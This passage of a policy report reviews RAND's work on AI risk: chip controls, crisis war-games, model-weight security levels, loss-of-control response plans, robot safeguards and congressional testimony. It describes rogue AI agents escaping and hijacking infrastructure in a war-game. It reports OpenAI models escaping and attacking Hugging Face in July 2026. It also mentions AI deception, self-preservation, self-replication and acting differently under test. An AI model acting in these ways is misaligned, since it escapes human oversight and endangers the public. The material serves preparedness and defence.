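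Chips are also a source of bargaining power. Brundage suggests that countries should get the newest chips only if they meet agreed safety and security standards. If a country broke the rules, suppliers could stop selling to it or switch off its chips remotely. Because a chip can do a limited number of calculations per second, inspectors could compare a country's total computing power with its declared uses and ask about any that was unaccounted for.

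RAND researchers have worked on parts of this argument. Kulp and colleagues (2024) studied controls built into the hardware, which might let exporters sell chips that the rules would otherwise restrict. Heim (2025) examined whether export controls could create an American-led global AI ecosystem.

Vaynman and Volpe object that the controls have not stopped China from approaching parity, citing the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek. This is evidence that controls cannot keep China out of the race, but not that they have had no effect, because nobody knows how close China would be without them. Companies can also get around the rules. Brundage cites a report that Chinese engineers flew suitcases of hard drives abroad to use computing power there. He adds that if China builds its own supply chain, tracking the world's chips will become harder and both sides may have less reason to negotiate.

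The most doubtful assumption is that the leader will use the extra time for safety. Much of the corner-cutting that Brundage describes happened at American companies, which can all buy the chips. A longer lead over China does not give extra time to a company whose closest competitor is in the same city. Controls can create time for testing, but something else, such as a legal requirement, has to make companies use it.

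The prisoner's dilemma model also suggests that China has more reason to accelerate if it expects to be denied chips and the benefits of American AI, because second place is then worth less to it. Offering chips in return for inspections gives it less reason to accelerate. The safety argument is therefore stronger for chip controls that a country can end by accepting inspections than for a permanent ban.

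### Safety as a competitive advantage

Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that careful countries may be the ones that win. Other analysts had divided the rivalry into five races, including the races to develop AGI, to gain military power from AI and to adopt AI throughout the economy. Jackson adds a longer contest over net benefits, in which a country that gains 100 from AI and loses 40 to accidents does worse than a more careful one that gains 80 and loses 10. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable with complex technologies.

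Jackson's argument works well for frequent, moderate accidents, because a country has time to learn from them and benefit from its caution. It works less well for a one-time catastrophe. A reckless country might reach AGI without an accident, and if it did cause a catastrophe, the careful country could suffer just as much. The argument gives governments a selfish reason to prevent ordinary failures, but they would still need an agreement on the worst ones.

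In their "AGI Rideout" strategy, Frelinger and Mueller also recommend resilience, but their aim is to deter a conflict over AI. They took inspiration from the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The strategy would cost money and could slow the companies that had to duplicate or disperse their equipment.

### What reasoning can show without data

Nobody has seen a race to AGI from beginning to end, so all of these strategies rest on deduction and analogy. Deduction is useful for identifying which facts matter, such as the size of the danger, the value of second place and the ability to detect cheating, which all affect whether caution can last in the prisoner's dilemma model. But these factors have to be estimated separately, and the model assumes that both governments have the same information and judge the risks alike.

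Different assumptions can also reverse a result. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* describes another model in which the United States and China would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse in this model, whereas it can help sustain cooperation in the model by Abraham and colleagues. The mathematics may be correct in both models, and only evidence about how governments behave could show which is closer to the truth.

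Assigning a probability to each step of an argument makes the assumptions clearer, but the probabilities are still judgments, not data. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, breaks the question of whether China would sabotage a rival's AI project into premises and puts the first at about 70 percent. If an argument had four such steps, each 70 percent likely given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 24 percent chance of being true. If each step were 90 percent likely, the chance would be 66 percent. Reasonable people could easily differ by 20 percentage points on every step.

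Some premises can be checked before AGI arrives. Researchers can record how long companies test their models, and engineers can find out whether inspectors could verify what a data center is doing. Brundage expected AI to make biological attacks dramatically easier by the end of 2025. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues in summer 2025 found no large benefit for novices, which counts against his timetable but not his point about competition. Fearon's argument has more support than most, because nuclear deterrence has a record of about eighty years and an attacker with AGI would still have to find every submarine. There is much less evidence about how leaders who are afraid would interpret a rival's progress in AI.

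## Games that simulate an AGI crisis

RAND has tried to learn how officials would reason in an AI crisis by running "Day After AGI" games, tabletop exercises in which participants act as decision-makers and discuss an unfolding scenario. It runs them through a program called the Infinite Potential platform. By October 2025, the team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, according to Girven, one of the researchers. Those games took more than 1,400 hours of players' time, with about thirteen people in each two-hour game. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, a page from the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, now reports hundreds of games.

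The researchers think the US government is more likely to deal with AGI by improvising during particular crises than mainly through policies made in advance. They want to find out beforehand what officials would need, and Girven describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

### How a game works

Ten to sixteen people take part without having to prepare. They speak from their own experience in some games, and in others they play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet secretaries and other senior officials who advise the president in a security crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and runs the meeting. Each player represents the interests of an office, such as the Treasury, but does not have to imitate the person who heads it.

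The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present, so players have to work with today's agencies, alliances and computer defenses.

In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public news about the crisis and answers their questions. The players then discuss what the government should aim for, what it could do and what might follow. In the second turn, they get another briefing, usually with worse news, and advise the president again. At the end, they review their first recommendations. Some groups also "backcast", working backward from the crisis to actions that could have prevented it or made it less harmful.

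A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND analysts who watched the game later compare the notes from several runs. They identify the questions on which the players' advice depended, the capabilities players wished they had, and the playbooks (plans written in advance for a type of emergency) they wanted. For example, if a group could not decide how to respond because it did not know who had attacked, the analysts would list the attacker's identity as a key issue and faster tracing of attacks as a capability. Notetakers also record needs that a discussion only implied, so some listed items are the analysts' inferences rather than the players' requests.

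### Robot Insurgency: an unknown attacker

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four games played over two months, starting in spring 2025. The researchers chose the scenario because people often name AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control as major dangers, and because an AI system that escaped human control would at first have to act through computer networks.

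| Players | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior officials, current or former | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Government staff, current or former | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

The officials came from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, and the State, Treasury and Commerce departments. They included former deputy secretaries from more than one administration.

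At the start of the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attackers have struck computer-controlled machines, including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world, but nobody knows who is responsible.

In all four games, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected of the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was an AI agent acting on its own, they thought the United States would have to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agent spread, which would be hard to do while also mobilizing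 against China.

Players looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense no matter who was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and their uncertainty made them favor more aggressive responses and more disruptive precautions.

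Many of the players' plans involved turning machines off, but they did not know which machines were most at risk or whether the government could shut down so many at once. Lacking a better guide, they started with the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. It covers most of what a modern country runs on, including energy, water, food and hospitals, so it is little help in deciding what to disconnect first. Players also asked how a shutdown would affect the economy and people who relied on these services.

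### Robot Insurgency: AI agents out of control

The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have found that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate with anyone, and nobody knows their goals.

Every group tried to fight back, but none knew how to do it well. Their ideas ranged from disconnecting an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. These weapons would also destroy equipment that hospitals and rescuers need, and they would leave copies of the agents running in other countries. Players wanted rules of engagement for this new kind of opponent and a better understanding of its motives, in case they could communicate with it.

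All the groups considered international cooperation essential, including with China. They wanted a private channel to Beijing on rogue AI, set up before any crisis so that both sides would already be familiar with the problem. They also worried that China or another state would exploit the emergency, and they asked for ways to deter that. These aims can conflict, because a show of force meant to discourage an invasion of Taiwan could also make Chinese officials less willing to share information about their networks.

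The players disagreed most about the role of the public. The subject came up in two games, where some players wanted civilians to help by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Neither group settled the argument, but both agreed that the government would need a plan for talking to the public. In one game, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks too, so officials might have no trustworthy way to talk to each other or to the public.

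Smith and colleagues single out three needs that players treated as priorities:

- the ability to analyze an unfamiliar AI system and a cyberattack quickly, which would help show who was responsible
- tougher infrastructure, with secure communications and backups for systems such as finance, food and health care
- a detailed plan for finding compromised machines, tracking them and shutting them down

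The first would be difficult for the government to build alone, because most people with the necessary skills work for AI companies. Players therefore suggested a partnership that officials could activate quickly. But a company whose model might have caused the attack would have reason to play down the evidence, so the government would still need some experts of its own.

Emergency off switches have a similar drawback. Players who discussed them while backcasting raised concerns about security and civil rights. An intruder who took over a remote switch could stop the water pumps it was supposed to protect. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines instead, which would be safer from hackers but require someone to reach each machine.

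Smith and colleagues offer the lists as possible subjects for research and investment, but do not recommend a particular program or budget. They intend to run the scenario again with some of the missing capabilities or draft playbooks in place. RAND also examined how to prepare for such an emergency in a separate report on loss of control.

The game was set in late 2025 or early 2026, and no such attack happened. That does not count against it, because the designers wanted to explore what an AI crisis could look like in the short term, not to predict one. The scenario assumes that AI agents can take over robots, drones and power systems, which would meet one of the four requirements in RAND's extinction analysis. The game shows how people might respond if AI agents had that control, but it provides no evidence about how easily they could get it.

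### A race with China and an engineered virus

The first published report in the series, by Predd and colleagues, covered six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that China's leaders have approved a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says its system has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

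Players first had to decide whether to believe either claim. A 12-month target might be a realistic schedule or a slogan, and a company asking for help has an incentive to exaggerate what it has built. Players wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself, at home and abroad. They also discussed what was slowing the American companies down, and many recommended more investment and looser energy regulation. Some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or classified data.

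The players then split over what mattered most. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

Players' choices also depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage. Those who did were more willing to bypass the government's normal procedures and to risk a less stable relationship with China. The players were in effect arguing about how much more first place is worth than second, which helps determine whether countries race in the prisoner's dilemma model by Abraham and colleagues. The games cannot establish the right value, but they suggest that officials in the same room might start from very different estimates.

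For *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten games with 119 participants, including senior officials and specialists. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Several governments and other groups then race to get similar weapons.

Players disagreed about whether AI makes biological weapons somewhat easier to develop or changes the threat completely. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or monitor the people most likely to misuse them. Restricting models would affect everyone, including vaccine scientists. Monitoring particular groups would miss an attacker nobody suspected, and would not have prevented the accident in the scenario. Another question was when the development or use of such a weapon should bring a military response.

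Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted closer monitoring of the spread of such weapons, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Better surveillance makes sense even to people who doubt that AI can help much with a pathogen, because it would also detect natural outbreaks. The case for restricting models depends much more on how much AI helps, which the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues left uncertain. The game could not reduce that uncertainty, because its designers assumed from the start that the virus existed.

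### Economic disruption

The largest report in the series came out on November 16, 2026. Sytsma, Anton Shenk, Richard Girven and Gregory Smith combined the results of 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026. The games used two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society", and the players came from government, companies and civil society groups. The researchers studied what a country would need in a period when its economy, the legitimacy of its institutions and its technical control over AI might all break down. They conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

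Unemployment came up in more games than any other issue. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs very quickly and that existing safety nets could not cope.

The 2020 pandemic shows why speed matters. US unemployment rose from 3.5 percent in February to nearly 15 percent in April. Many state offices could not process claims on time, and Congress added $600 a week to normal benefits. But most of those jobs came back, and total employment recovered in a little over two years. Most states pay regular unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, on the assumption that people will find similar work. If AGI eliminated most accounting or programming jobs, workers might need several years to train for another occupation, and their benefits would run out long before then. A playbook for this kind of crisis would therefore need to specify how to send out money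 quickly, how long support should last, and who would pay for it.

The players' agreement suggests that people with different jobs doubt the same institutions. It does not predict unemployment, because the players were responding to scenarios in which advanced AI was already causing severe economic disruption. Other economists expect AI to affect work more slowly, as companies reorganize around it, and a game that starts in the middle of a crisis cannot test that view.

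### Who holds the information

RAND has also used games to study the role of people outside government. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) argue that governments alone probably cannot manage the risks from advanced AI in time, because private firms do most of the research and the technology advances faster than regulation. They looked for ways businesses and civil society groups could make up for some of what governments fail to do. Their evidence included five tabletop exercises, published research, and interviews with people who work in these organizations.

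*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the same dependence on companies. Governments in the exercises had to rely on whatever the AI developer chose to tell them, and international talks moved too slowly to help during the crisis. The paper proposes agreements that countries could activate quickly, and suggests that governments use public funding and purchasing contracts as leverage to get more information. A government can make regular disclosure a condition of a contract, but it has less leverage over a developer that does not need its money.

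Players in Robot Insurgency asked for faster analysis, and players in Two Moonshots asked for a way to check companies' claims. These requests and the European results reflect the most consistent finding from RAND's games, that officials would have to make urgent decisions using information that companies control. This finding is easy to check outside a game by looking at what the law requires companies to report and how soon.

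### RAND's gaming tradition and the limits of games

RAND's social scientists were running political games by the mid-1950s, in which players acted as governments in Cold War crises. In the 1980s, its researchers replaced some players with computer programs. The Day After format dates from the early 1990s, when RAND used it to explore crises over the spread of nuclear weapons.

In the RAND paper *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, Schwabe (1994) writes that gaming is "not a solution method" and that a good game improves understanding. He recommends using games alongside other methods, as Cibralic and colleagues later did, and leaves open whether gaming ever became as rigorous as its early supporters had hoped.

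Games are good at exposing gaps in a plan. An official may assume that someone else has the authority to shut down a city's self-driving cars, and discover the mistake only when another player asks who would give the order. But a plan may exist even if the players don't know about it. The US government has had a National Cyber Incident Response Plan since 2016, which divides the work among agencies, though it wasn't written with self-spreading AI agents in mind. Analysts filled 33 of the 50 places in the Robot Insurgency games, and many may not have known what the agencies had prepared. RAND would have to check each apparent gap with the people responsible.

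The games provide no evidence about how likely a crisis is, and unanimity among a few groups is weak statistical evidence of what other groups would do. If each group had a 47 percent chance of asking for a private channel to China, all four groups would ask for one in about 5 percent of such series (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). All four could therefore make a request that only about half of all groups would make.

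The design of a scenario also shapes the results. Players in the Robot Insurgency games said they needed to know who had attacked, but the designers had withheld that information. They wanted Chinese help once they learned that the agents had spread worldwide, which no country could have contained alone. The second turn follows a script, so a group that recommends mobilizing against China in the first turn does not face China's reaction. All the players advise the same president, so nobody tries to outwit them by playing the Chinese government or the AI agents.

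The choice of players may also have affected the results. RAND looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI or might have to, then asked them and its own experts for more names. It also invited policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. People who consider AGI a distraction were probably less likely to be invited or to accept. RAND's staff also wrote the scenarios, led the discussions and interpreted the notes, so their opinions could have influenced every stage.

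The four Robot Insurgency groups differed enough that comparing them might have been informative. Nine of the twelve players in the third group were junior analysts, while the fourth was all current and former officials. If the officials had been more cautious about attributing the attack to China, that would have been a useful finding about who should advise in such a crisis. Smith and colleagues report how many groups raised some of the issues, but not whether the officials' advice differed from the analysts'. They also made small changes to the scenario between games, which would complicate a comparison.

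A separate series of games gives some support to RAND's results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) drew on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about possible futures for AI, run over four years. Like RAND's work, it found that races to develop AI were destabilizing, that international cooperation was crucial to limiting catastrophic risks, and that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of governments. The agreement is stronger evidence because different people designed these games. But the conclusions, like RAND's, rely on facilitators' observations, and the players may have shared many beliefs with RAND's players.

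RAND could get stronger evidence from the repeat games that Smith and colleagues have in mind. One version might let players trace the attack quickly. If RAND randomly assigned groups to play with or without that ability, it could measure whether faster tracing made groups less likely to recommend military action against China. RAND would need far more than four games, because one forceful player can change a group's decision, but each game takes only two hours and RAND has already run hundreds.

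## Securing models and preparing for loss of control

Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency game had to improvise a response to AI agents that had already escaped. Other RAND researchers have worked out which safeguards people would need in advance against the theft of AI models, loss of control and the hijacking of robots.

### What a thief would gain

A trained AI model is made up of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues examined what it would take to protect weights from different kinds of attackers. Matheny co-wrote an interim version in 2023.

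GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the pieces of words that LLMs process. Someone who stole the model's weights could therefore produce 75,000 words, about the length of a novel, for 50 cents, without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. In RAND's biology experiment, the LLMs refused many dangerous questions, but such refusals offer much less protection once an attacker has the weights.

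The study leaves out models that companies publish for anyone to download, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

### The five security levels

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies and four more had previously, so more than half had ties to the kind of company the report advises. The rest were security specialists from government and industry, including two experts on insider threats.

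The researchers sorted attackers into five categories by skill and resources. They then listed 38 ways to steal model weights, most of which attackers had already used against real systems. Experts helped them score how feasible each method was for each category, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The researchers then assigned safeguards to five security levels, one for each category. A safeguard generally belongs at the lowest level whose attackers could use the method it blocks. For example, if a method scored 1 for the three weakest categories and 3 for the fourth, the safeguard against it would first appear at level 4.

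| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Tightly restricted access, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
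| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. Eight of the 38 methods were infeasible for the three weakest categories of attacker but feasible for state attackers, so a company that planned only for criminals could overlook all eight.

Extra layers of security help most if they fail independently. If each layer stopped 70 percent of attackers, an attacker would get through two layers 9 percent of the time (0.3²), four layers 0.8 percent of the time and eight layers 0.007 percent of the time. But an attacker could avoid every layer if an employee left a copy of the weights on a poorly protected server.

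The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about levels 4 and 5, so the levels are least certain for the attackers who could do the most with a stolen model. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable governments. Evidence from past attacks can't settle the disagreement, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of advanced state operations they knew of had never become public.

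### Recommendations

Nevo and colleagues advise companies to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to the weights, and have those people work through software that makes copying difficult. They also recommend setting up programs to detect disloyal employees and having skilled outside teams try to break in. Many of the experts independently favored confidential computing, which protects data inside a processor while the data is in use, but the technology was not ready for this purpose in mid-2024.

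The experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The argument for limits is that frontier models are so large that a low cap would make copying them out slow. A two-terabyte model would take about 23 days to leave through a connection capped at one megabyte per second, but less than six hours with a cap a hundred times higher. Critics thought limits would be ineffective and would severely interfere with legitimate work.

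Nevo and colleagues judged that level 5 was not possible in 2024 and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Some of the measures could take years to put in place, so a company that waited until it had a dangerous model would start too late. The researchers did not specify which models need which level.

### How companies and governments use the levels

Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends protection from roughly RAND's level 2 to level 4, depending on what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 11 companies' policies covered the security of model weights, while nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A May 2026 draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, bases a proposed data center standard on RAND's top level.

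Current and former officials use the levels in policy debates, but the levels are not binding in the United States. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, there was no sign that the government would force companies to improve their security.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the method beyond weights to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, and lists 44 ways they could leak. An employee can give away an important idea in a short conversation, so a company cannot protect its ideas by guarding one file. RAND presents the resulting five levels as a way to assess protection, not as instructions.

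A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that American security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of distilling US frontier models. RAND's security levels include limits on how many questions one account can ask, but a company that sells its model's answers to millions of customers cannot hide those answers.

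### Security at the leading companies in 2026

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to security reviews described by the *Financial Times*. They could probably keep out criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, said that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

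Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Outsiders could miss safeguards that a company keeps secret. But Anthropic conceded in its August risk report that its protections did not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers using previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer met that standard.

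*Closing the AI Security Gap* gives a similar rating of level 3, with exceptions above and below it. Anthropic had adopted at least one level 4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run. It had also limited outgoing data, but through its network rather than the hardware that level 4 requires. In April 2026, however, an unauthorized group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model, on the day of its limited release. This is different from stealing the model's weights, but level 3 calls for suppliers to be as secure as the company itself.

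The essay recommends starting with models that companies use only internally. These may be more capable than the public ones, and some have no safeguards because researchers need to study them that way. OpenAI's policy requires extra protection during development only for models that have reached, or that it expects to reach, its highest category of danger, so a model could pose more risk than any on sale and still not qualify.

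Better security would also slow the companies down. Rosen says they would have to isolate their systems, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. A company that did this alone could fall behind its competitors, which is a reason to impose the same rules on all of them. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies should "be required to do a lot more". She was one of the experts Nevo and colleagues thanked in their 2024 report, so her support is not entirely independent of it.

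### Emergency plans for loss of control

Measures that protect an AI system from theft can also make it harder for the system to copy itself to outside computers. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) considers how to respond if prevention fails. It defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

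The definition doesn't specify how severe an incident must be to count as an emergency. When OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026, oversight had failed but the damage was far from catastrophic, so officials could disagree about whether to declare an emergency. Somani and colleagues recognize this problem and want governments and developers to agree on a definition and criteria for detection.

They divide the response into three stages:

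| Stage | AI developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Make tests for warning signs more reliable and consistent | Share information and track computing resources |
| Escalation | Decide in advance how to raise an alarm, and practice it | Consider mandatory reporting, and protect whistleblowers |
| Containment | Prepare fast, flexible measures and research better ones | Strengthen the security of weights and techniques |

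Warning signs of loss of control include deception, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to replicate without help. Developers look for them mainly by testing models before release and monitoring them in use, with few checks by outsiders. A model may behave differently in a test than in use, so a good test result can be misleading. Monitoring is harder for models that anyone can download, because users can change them and run them where the developer cannot see.

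Escalation was the clearest gap in 2025, because companies had no common threshold for treating an incident as an emergency. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' safety frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. An employee who sees a worrying result needs to know whom to call and whether that person can shut the system down.

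Somani and colleagues consider ordinary containment tools such as firewalls essential but possibly insufficient. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

Others had worked on such plans before RAND. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) had treated loss of control as one of three scenarios for which the US government should prepare. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). But when Gruetzemacher reviewed the field in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), most research still concerned prevention. He separates incidents in which people could regain control at an extremely high cost from those in which they could not regain it at all. Somani and colleagues' containment measures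 could help only with the first kind.

### Robots as a route into the physical world

An AI system that escaped onto the internet would do more damage if it could also control machines. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". The paper counts drones and self-driving cars as robots, along with household machines. The attacker might be a criminal, a hostile government or an AGI acting on its own.

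Their greatest concern is a robot that moves easily, handles objects skillfully and carries a computer powerful enough to run AGI. Each of these features also makes the robot more useful, so most restrictions would have an economic cost. A hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do little harm, but the same limits keep it from caring for an elderly person or repairing a power line.

Vermeer and colleagues propose three layers of protection. Manufacturers should first design robots to be safe, including when they malfunction. Next come physical and digital security, and finally laws, from liability rules to bans on the most dangerous combinations of features. Their examples include:

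- using narrow AI rather than AGI to control a robot's movements
- limiting the speed and grip strength of robots that work near people
- allowing software updates only through a cable at an authorized charging station
- making robots obey radio signals that keep them away from sensitive places

They prefer specialized robots to general-purpose ones and would give each robot only the abilities its job requires. They would ban civilian robots that combine weapons, general abilities and AGI, but accept that inspectors would struggle to check so many machines and that manufacturers might find loopholes.

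The charging-station rule would make it harder for an outsider to send malicious instructions to robots while they were working. It would not help if the manufacturer's own update were malicious, because authorized stations would deliver it to every robot. The choice of supplier therefore matters, and Vermeer and colleagues worry that Chinese companies could come to dominate the market. They suggest the United States protect its robot industry, which would also serve an economic purpose and might be popular even with people who doubt the threat.

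The paper does not test whether one attacker could take over many kinds of robots at once. A mass hijacking would be easiest if the robots shared a flaw, so variety among manufacturers would offer some protection. The paper also exaggerates the problem by comparing the number of robots worldwide with the size of the US federal workforce. Still, the argument for acting early is sound, because changing a design before production starts is cheaper and faster than recalling millions of robots.

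### Testing and warning time

Companies can test parts of these proposals. At level 4, for example, security teams regularly try to extract the weights themselves. If they succeed, the defenses are inadequate, but even if they fail, a more capable attacker might still succeed, possibly without leaving a trace. Emergency plans are harder to test, and Romanosky and colleagues say it is uncertain how effective legal and policy measures would be against catastrophic AI harm.

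The proposals also need very different amounts of warning. The highest security levels need years of preparation, and the robot rules work best before the robots are on sale. Emergency containment might have only hours or days. It succeeds only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to contain < time the AI needs to get out of reach

Suppose detection takes 48 hours, the decision takes 24 and containment takes 12, for a total of three and a half days. That is fast enough if the AI needs a week to establish itself on outside computers. If it needs only one day, even an instant decision would come too late, and the only solutions are to detect the escape sooner or to slow the AI down. Hardware limits on outgoing data could slow it down by stretching the time needed to copy the weights to weeks.

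The July 2026 incident provides a little evidence about detection. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models attacked, announced on July 16 that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. OpenAI revealed days later that its models were responsible, according to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). OpenAI may have known before then, but outsiders could not count on it to warn them first. Mandatory reporting, which Somani and colleagues suggest governments consider, could shorten that delay.

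Vermeer's argument that extinction threats would develop slowly is only partly reassuring, because an AI could escape control long before it could threaten everyone. People might still have years to act but no good way to do so. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that another RAND study examined global technical options for stopping a rogue AI and found that none was reliable and all would be extremely costly.

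## What RAND told Congress

RAND's experts spoke to congressional committees about AI at least six times between February 2023 and March 2025. In 2023 they asked for new requirements for AI companies, such as reporting their largest training runs. In 2025 RAND's witness asked the government to study AI, use it and plan for emergencies, but left the question of regulation to others.

### How testimony differs from a report

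A witness normally submits a written statement, summarizes it aloud in five minutes and then answers questions. The RAND statements by Matheny and Mitre are two or three pages each, and the opinions in each are the witness's alone. In a footnote to each statement, RAND describes the "robust and exacting" quality-assurance process for its research publications and adds that "this testimony is not a research publication", though its witnesses routinely draw on its research.

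RAND may still have checked these texts before the hearings, but it does not present them as findings. Readers of a full report can usually trace its conclusions back to the data and methods. A short statement that lists eight recommendations has no room to compare any of them with an alternative. Answers to questions are even less rigorous, because the witness composes them on the spot.

The committee also chooses the hearing's subject. A witness at a hearing on cyber weapons has little reason to bring up pandemics, so omitting a topic is weak evidence that the witness thought it unimportant.

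### Matheny in the spring of 2023

On February 28, 2023, Matheny joined the heads of other research organizations at an open meeting of the House Intelligence Committee. According to RAND (2023), he spoke about synthetic biology and AI as threats to national security.

Matheny (2023) testified to the Senate Homeland Security Committee on March 8. In his testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, he said the country was unprepared for new cyber weapons, large disinformation attacks and advanced biological weapons. He thought the government would struggle with these dangers because private companies were driving AI, the technology was moving faster than policy, and most people able to assess it worked outside government. He also expected intelligence agencies to have trouble telling harmless uses of AI from malicious ones.

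Most of his eight recommendations were modest, such as hiring private experts part-time, gathering more intelligence on foreign AI and spending more on biodefense. In two, he went further and asked officials to consider a regulatory framework for AI, and to consider tracking where the powerful computers used for AI go and what people do with them.

The hearing had a smaller audience than planned. Senator Ron Johnson wanted the psychologist Jordan Peterson to testify by video, but the chairman, Gary Peters, insisted that witnesses come in person. Johnson then announced that Republicans would not attend, according to the committee's record, *Artificial Intelligence: Risks and Opportunities* (2023). Peters's opening remarks dealt with biased and opaque algorithms, false information, China and jobs, but did not mention biological weapons.

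Matheny was more specific on April 19, before the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. In his written statement, *Artificial Intelligence: Challenges and Opportunities for the Department of Defense* (2023), he proposed using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry, to make companies report three things:

- computing clusters with more than 1,000 AI chips
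- training runs of more than 10²⁷ "bit operations"
- trained models with more than 100 billion parameters, another name for weights

He also wanted cloud companies with Pentagon contracts to check the identity of every customer before letting them train a large model, much as banks check who opens an account. He supported strong export controls on chips, but would allow licenses for harmless uses if the exporter could slow the chips down remotely.

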